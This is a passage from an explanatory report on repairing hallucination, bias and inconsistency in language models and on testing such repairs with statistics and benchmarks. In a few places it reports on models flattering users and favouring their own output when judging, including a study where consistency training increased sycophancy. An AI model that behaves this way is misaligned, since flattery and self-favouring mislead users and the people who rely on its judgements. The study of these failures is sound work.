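A higher temperature restores variety. If 60% of the engineers in a model's stories are men at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds and lowers the share to about 55%. But it also makes factual answers less accurate. Suppose the model gives Einstein's correct birthday a probability of 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 evenly among the 364 wrong dates. If it chooses the whole date at once, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of the correct date to about 0.14, because each of the many wrong dates gains a little. A temperature of 0 would give the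 correct date every time, but it could also make every engineer in the stories a man.

An operator can use different temperatures for stories and factual questions. Neither setting can supply Joan Tremlett's birthday.

### Changing the training data

Rebalancing changes how often each pattern appears in the training text. If 60 of every 100 sentences about engineers have "he" and 40 have "she", counting each "she" sentence one and a half times makes the totals equal. Training then pushes the model towards a 50/50 split. The extra weight also applies to everything else in those sentences, so if a larger share of the women than the men are students, the model will learn to describe engineers as students more often.

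Very rare kinds of text are difficult to rebalance. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. Raising its share to 1% would take nearly six copies of each document if it started at 0.18%, and about 144 if it started at 0.007%. Filtering less or collecting more text would be better than making copies. More text would not necessarily reduce prejudice, because some online text mocks the dialect. Rebalancing the pretraining text also does not change later training stages, and the paper cites evidence that reward models often score this dialect lower.

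Developers can instead add fine-tuning examples that show the desired treatment. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 2,019 tweets in African American English, and standard English versions with the same meaning, from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated the dialect versions worse, especially when they saw both versions together.

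The researchers then trained models to give both versions the score the standard one originally received. This reduced the average gap when the models rated tweets separately, but when the models compared tweets side by side, the improvement did not hold for every trait. A debiasing prompt helped in most cases, but its effect varied from run to run. The weak result on comparisons matters because employers who use a model to rank applicants are asking it to compare them.

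For hallucination, the obvious data repair is to add missing facts. If enough pages stated Joan Tremlett's birthday, a newly trained model could learn it. Copying every fact that appears only once would reduce the count of singletons to zero without adding any missing facts. The singleton rate estimates the missing facts only if the text is a natural sample. Repetition can still change how often a model guesses while making it less calibrated, as it did in some of Miao and Kearns' experiments.

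Adding paraphrases should reduce inconsistency, since it shows the model the same answer after several wordings, but the results are mixed. In the Capital One study, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on reworded questions with their correct answers. On the MuSiQue test, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 8% to 22% and consistency from 48.2% to 69.3%. On TriviaQA, that share fell from 56% to 24% and consistency from 77.8% to 58.2%.

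Paraphrases are no more dependable as a repair for bias. Kazi, Inani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models*, trained older models on one bias test and evaluated them on another. Training on paraphrases instead of the original sentences raised the rate at which GPT-3.5 chose the gender stereotype from 41% to 51%, but lowered it from 28% to 19% for DistilBERT, a small model.

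### Rewards for accurate confidence

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model's stated confidence less accurate. Damani and colleagues (2025) proposed a reward that corrects this. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward works out as

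p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the reward is still highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

| Chance of being right | Average reward for stating that chance | Average reward for claiming certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.014 (the best guess for Joan Tremlett) | 0.0002 | −0.972 |

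In Damani and colleagues' experiments, training with this reward made models much better calibrated than rewarding correctness alone, with no loss of accuracy. The trained model may still name a date for Joan Tremlett, since even a guess with a 1.4% chance of being right earns slightly more than zero on average. But if it also states its confidence as 1.4%, the user has a warning, and the operator can replace every answer below a chosen confidence with "I don't know".

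The method needs questions with known answers, because someone has to determine c. It therefore suits factual questions better than stories about engineers, where no single story is wrong. It could also correct false confidence like that in the Einstein example, if the training questions include enough similar traps.

Training a model on examples of abstention is simpler but less precise. Joren and colleagues replaced some of the answers in their fine-tuning data with "I don't know". The resulting models often gave more correct answers, but they still hallucinated more often than they abstained. In some versions, Mistral abstained more and answered fewer questions correctly.

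### Training for agreement

Developers can add the comparison between wordings that the pretraining loss lacks. Pres and colleagues propose maximizing

performance on the usual objective + λ × average φ

Here φ is 0 if the answers to related questions are consistent and −1 if they contradict each other, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. The usual objective has to stay in the formula because a model could otherwise avoid contradicting itself by answering "I don't know" to everything or by giving everyone the birthday 1 January.

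The Capital One study puts this idea into practice. During training, the model answers six wordings of each question, and each answer earns a reward for its similarity to the answers for the other wordings. On short factual questions, correct answers earn an additional reward. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Test | Exactly correct, before → after | Consistency, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56% → 77% | 77.8% → 91.3% |
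| HotpotQA | 37% → 45% | 62.5% → 73.6% |
| MuSiQue | 8% → 23% | 48.2% → 72.3% |
| 2Wiki | 28% → 39% | 65.5% → 77.8% |

The model was also rewarded for correct answers, so consistency alone does not explain the rise in accuracy. A test with the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B compared the two rewards separately and together. On TriviaQA, 51.5% of its answers were exactly correct with the consistency reward alone, 54.0% with the accuracy reward alone and 60.0% with both. For long answers, the researchers used only the consistency reward. Consistency rose on both long-answer tests, but accuracy, as judged by another model, rose from 74% to 78% on one and fell from 61% to 59% on the other.

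Rewarding agreement can also hide a guess. Suppose a model answers "1 January" to five wordings of the question about Joan Tremlett and "12 March" to the sixth. Each "1 January" matches four of the other five answers and earns a reward of 0.8, while "12 March" earns 0. Training therefore changes the sixth answer to "1 January", which is also wrong. The error is now persistent, and rephrasing the question no longer reveals it. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training increased sycophancy in models built for the purpose.

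Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, used fine-tuning examples instead of a reward to teach a model to restate the question, paraphrase it and check that its answer stays the same. To measure inconsistency, Choi took the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across three wordings of every question. The paper reports a logarithm of the average standard deviation. The table shows that average in percentage points, and lower numbers mean more consistent accuracy.

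| Model and subject | Accuracy, before → after | Inconsistency, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
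| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Llama's large improvement is less impressive than it looks because Choi selected questions that this same model answered reliably in some wordings but not in others. Almost any change to its weights would probably have made it look more consistent on those questions. Mistral and Qwen, which the selection does not favour in this way, improved less. Llama also lost more than five points of accuracy in mathematics, which Choi describes as a possible trade-off between consistency and correctness.

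### Editing activations

Engineers can also change the numbers that a network computes while it runs, called activations, and leave the weights as they are. After their anti-bias prompts failed, Karvonen and Marks used this method on openly available models:

1. They ran a model on prompts about different groups, for example Black and white people, and averaged the activations for each group at every layer.
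2. The difference between the two averages gave a direction that represents race in the network. They found a direction for gender in the same way.
3. While the model screened applicants, a program moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along these directions.

The difference in interview rates fell to less than 1 percentage point in most cases and stayed below 2.5 points in all of them. The directions came from a separate set of artificial prompts, so the method was not fitted to the job applications. It also worked when only a college affiliation revealed an applicant's race, which deleting names would not hide.

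As a side effect, scores on the general knowledge test MMLU fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral, and by 1–3.7% for the Gemma 3 models. A cruder version, which removed the directions completely, left some models unable to give valid answers. The edit could also do harm in tasks where sex or ancestry is relevant, such as some medical questions.

The same approach can add a tendency instead of removing one. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes models that prefer to continue a dialect text in standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room". The researchers used causal tracing to choose layers, and adding a dialect direction to the activations there changed the models' preference more than prompts, a special decoding method or light fine-tuning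 did.

### Editing weights

Editing the weights comes closest to correcting one line of a program. Some methods treat part of a layer as a memory. A list of numbers k represents the subject, such as "Joan Tremlett", and multiplying it by the layer's table of weights W produces another list, Wk, which helps determine the answer. To make the layer produce v instead, an engineer can replace W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

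Here kᵀk is the sum of the squares of the numbers in k. Multiplying the new weights by k gives exactly v. For another subject, represented by j, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀj) / (kᵀk)

The last fraction measures how far the two representations overlap. If it is 0, the other subject is unaffected, and if it is 0.2, the other subject receives a fifth of the change intended for Joan Tremlett. Correcting the clerk's table did not have this problem because each person had a separate row. Practical methods, including the one Meng and colleagues developed along with causal tracing, adjust the formula to disturb typical inputs less, but they still change weights that many facts share.

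An edit should also change some related answers. A model that gave Joan Tremlett's birthday as 1 January may also have called her a Capricorn, so correcting the date to 30 November should change her star sign to Sagittarius. Pres and colleagues describe this as a consistency requirement, meaning that a new fact should change every answer it implies or contradicts. Cohen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and found that editing methods often failed to update related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

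Even the edited fact may not come out correctly in ordinary use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2025) found that editing methods succeeded in 38.5% of cases under realistic conditions, while earlier studies had reported more than 96%. The main reason for the gap was that the earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding tokens at every step of its answer. If the correct answer was "November 30", a model that would have started with "January" was given "November" and only had to supply "30". The tests also revealed how long the answer should be.

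Yang and colleagues then made many edits to the same model, one after another, as a company would have to do to fix errors its users report. The methods failed badly by 1,000 edits. The formula suggests that this is partly because each edit slightly disturbs the results of the others. Weight editing is therefore a poor way to correct thousands of birthdays, and it is even less suited to bias or inconsistency, which don't come from one wrong fact.

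### Fewer false answers or more true ones

Most repairs for hallucination make a model abstain more often, and some of the answers it withholds would have been right. In tests by Joren and colleagues, models correctly answered 35–62% of questions for which the retrieved text was insufficient, because they had already learned the fact, could fill a gap in the text or guessed correctly.

Suppose a system answers 40 questions for which the retrieved text is insufficient, and gets 16 right and 24 wrong. A rule that blocks answers when the text is insufficient would prevent the 24 wrong answers but lose the 16 correct ones. If a correct answer is worth one point, the rule is worthwhile only if each wrong answer does more than two-thirds of a point of harm.

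Joren and colleagues tested a more selective filter. A simple formula combines the model's own estimate that its answer is correct with another model's judgment of whether the retrieved text is sufficient, and the system abstains if the resulting score is below a threshold. Among the questions the system answered, the share it got right rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, depending on the model and the questions. For Gemma on the hardest set, where only 18.4% of its answers were correct, using both signals worked no better than using the model's own estimate alone.

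Because the filter is separate from the model, an operator can change the threshold without retraining anything. A medical service might choose a high threshold and leave many questions unanswered, while a creative writing tool could set it low enough to answer almost everything.

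## How to judge whether a repair worked

If a company retrains its chatbot to say "I don't know" when it lacks a person's birthday, getting that answer once doesn't show that the repair worked. The old version may have sometimes given the same answer, and the new one may still invent a date the next time someone asks. By contrast, one lookup is enough to check that a birthday has been corrected in a table.

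An engineer has to report an error rate instead of calling the bug closed. This rate is the share of wrong answers over a stated set of prompts, with a range that allows for chance. The engineer also has to state the settings, such as the temperature, and what counts as an error, because hallucination benchmarks define errors differently. For bias, the rate might be the share of engineers in a model's stories who are men. For inconsistency, it is the share of questions that get conflicting answers.

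### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the repaired chatbot correctly answers all 300 questions in a random sample of those that users ask. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 0.05 when p is 1%. A higher error rate would make the result even less likely, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 1%. For n questions answered without a mistake, the limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05, which is close to 3/n when n is large.

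| Correct answers, with no errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One corrected answer rules out almost nothing.

Comparing two versions takes more prompts, because chance affects both results. If the old error rate is p₁ and the new one p₂, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

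The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference where none exists at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test a power of 80%, which is its chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a fall from 5% to 3%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500 prompts per version. With only 300 each, the engineer would expect 15 errors before the repair and 9 after, and the test would detect the improvement only about a quarter of the time. Small changes in bias are just as hard to confirm. Showing that the share of men among fictional engineers has fallen from 60% to 55% takes about 1,530 stories from each version.

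Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because only the prompts that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If the new version corrects 3% of the answers and introduces errors in another 1%, the error rate falls by two points, and about 780 prompts are enough to detect the change.

Repeating a question makes occasional failures easier to find. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of answering it correctly in all of 100 independent attempts. To have a 95% chance, it would need to be right 99.95% of the time. A single answer, such as one in a user's screenshot, therefore doesn't prove that a repair worked or failed.

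### Why paraphrases are not independent trials

If an engineer reached 300 prompts by writing 300 versions of the question about Joan Tremlett's birthday, the results would show how stable one answer is and almost nothing about the model's accuracy on other people's birthdays. The model would probably answer most of the versions correctly if it had learned the date and get most of them wrong if it hadn't.

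Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A test of 30 questions with ten versions each has 300 prompts. The number of independent trials they are worth depends on ρ, the correlation between errors on versions of the same question. They are worth 300 trials if ρ is 0, about 107 if ρ is 0.2, and only 30 if ρ is 1. If the model made no errors, the upper limit on its error rate would be roughly 1%, 3% or 10%, respectively.

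Paraphrases are still useful for measuring inconsistency, as long as the engineer counts questions and not wordings.

### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind test that combines repeated attempts with related prompts. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that require the same skill but change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

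The tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) are meant to be easy for people. The exam includes a family of prompts only if at least three of four people solved its original prompt without tools. Each of 18 models then received every prompt six times.

The strictest score estimates the chance that a model would get 16 answers in a family right, four for each of its four prompts. Suppose a model gets three prompts right every time and the fourth five times out of six. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four of those six answers avoid the wrong one, so one wrong answer lowers the family's score from 1 to 1/3. The last column of the table shows what the score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

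| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 | All 16, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% (±4.3) | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% (±5.2) | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% (±5.8) | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% (±6.4) | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% (±7.3) | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% (±7.6) | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% (±6.0) | 0.2% |

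The models did much better on all 16 than they would have if their errors had been independent, because the errors were concentrated on particular prompts. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were persistent. It had a 97.9% chance of getting a prompt right at least once in four attempts and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in the strictest score came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and half from prompts it got right only some of the time.

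This concentration also makes the scores more uncertain. Kelly and colleagues resampled whole families and got a margin of ±1.5 points on GPT-6.2 Astra's single-attempt score. Treating its 3,264 answers as independent would have given about ±0.5.

Among the 12 best models, the correlation between related prompts was only 0.09–0.20, so by the formula above, the 544 prompts are worth roughly 340–430 independent ones. The correlation would probably be much higher for prompts about a missing birthday, since every wording depends on the same fact. The low correlation also means that success on one prompt is a poor guarantee of success on related ones. Each of these models failed just one of the four prompts in 61–85% of the families where it made any error. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

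About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, so the scores are a limited measure of hallucination or bias. In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, like the models that recommended walking to the car wash. More reasoning helped mainly with symbols and text, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's strictest score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

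The scores are not error rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one model in an earlier group fail. They also didn't ask people to repeat the tasks. People got 90.8% of the original prompts right on a single attempt, below the top 12 models' accuracy on the whole test, so people might also do much worse if they had to be right 16 times.

### Why the repaired examples can't be the test

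Engineers often start with a list of questions that the model got wrong. Asking those questions again after the repair overstates the improvement, and can show one even if the repair did nothing. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of error on each of 1,000 questions, so it gets about 50 wrong. If an engineer makes a repair that has no effect and asks those 50 again, the model will get 47 or 48 of them right, and the engineer may report that the repair fixed 95% of the errors.

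A repaired model may also pass a test because the repair taught it those particular answers. If an edit to the weights corrects the birthday of the surveyor Joan Tremlett, the model will pass a test that asks only for her birthday, but it may still get another surveyor's wrong. The test therefore needs new questions of the same kind, which the engineers did not use to design or train the repair.

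Related prompts have to be kept together in either the training set or the test set, or the training examples will reveal part of the test. Google DeepMind published 28 complete families from its exam and kept the other 108 private. Even a private test becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose among many versions, since the version that scores best will have done so partly by luck on those prompts.

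### Checking for new errors

A change to a model's weights or prompt can also affect its answers to unrelated questions. *PAPER2LLM++* (2026) studies how to keep updating a model with findings from new research papers. It reports that changing the weights can improve the model's performance on the newest findings while losing some of the earlier gains. Software engineers call such a loss a regression, and they look for one by running the old and new versions on prompts unrelated to the repair and reading the answers that changed from right to wrong. If the repair spoils 1% of these answers, a test of 300 independent prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one spoiled answer. If it spoils one in 1,000, the same chance requires about 3,000 prompts.

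A model can get worse on one set of prompts without a general loss of ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 84% to 51% within three months, while its performance on some other tasks had improved (described in *Q003 prompt degradation*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that they saw no evidence of lost capability. They thought the model's behaviour had changed on certain prompts, and that slightly different prompts would bring the ability out. The distinction matters for judging the model, but a company whose product sends the old prompt still gets wrong answers.

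The testing program can also produce false regressions. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) re-examines an earlier experiment in which some models had seemed to fail. The more likely cause was a 60-second timeout in the researchers' own program, which recorded slow responses as connection failures and so penalized models that reason at length. The researchers couldn't confirm this because the models had been retired. Ten of the 15 models in their study became unavailable within three months, so a team that wants a before-and-after comparison should save the old version's answers while that version is still available.

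Error rates also become outdated even when the model stays the same, because people ask new questions. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) used models' scores on one month's programming problems to predict their scores on problems released later. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average prediction error was 0.082 for problems released one month later and 0.187 for those released a year later.

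### Do known weaknesses disappear?

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. This comes close to testing whether errors of this kind are permanent, as some people infer from the mathematics of hallucination. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the effect size and compared its value on 30 September 2026 with the original result. They call a finding expired if a fifth of the original effect or less remains.

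| Result | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing references, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse, social biases, invented software packages |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring one's own output when judging, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

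In 2023, 55% of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely made any up. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes the rate of invented references for leading models as at or approaching zero.

The expired findings lasted about 16 months after publication on average, according to Gubailovsky's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026). Models stopped reasoning too long about simple arithmetic after six weeks, but kept giving a stereotyped description of Black women as resilient for more than three years. The average leaves out the 28 findings that have not expired. Gubailovsky also reports that about 60% of the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication, so a typical weakness lasts longer than the average suggests.

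Academic studies are often too slow to catch such changes. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online.

These results are strong evidence that at least some known errors aren't permanent. They don't contradict the bound on rare facts, which a model can avoid by abstaining. They come from successive models, so they don't show that anyone repaired an existing one.

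The choice of findings may exaggerate the progress. Some developers may have trained their models on the published examples, which would make the original experiments a poor test for the same reason that repaired examples are a poor test. Humanity's First Exam may understate the progress, because its designers looked for new prompts that recent models got wrong.

A finding can also count as "expired" while the error still happens. If the rate of fake references had fallen only from 55% to 11%, the finding would still count as expired, although about one reference in nine would be fake.
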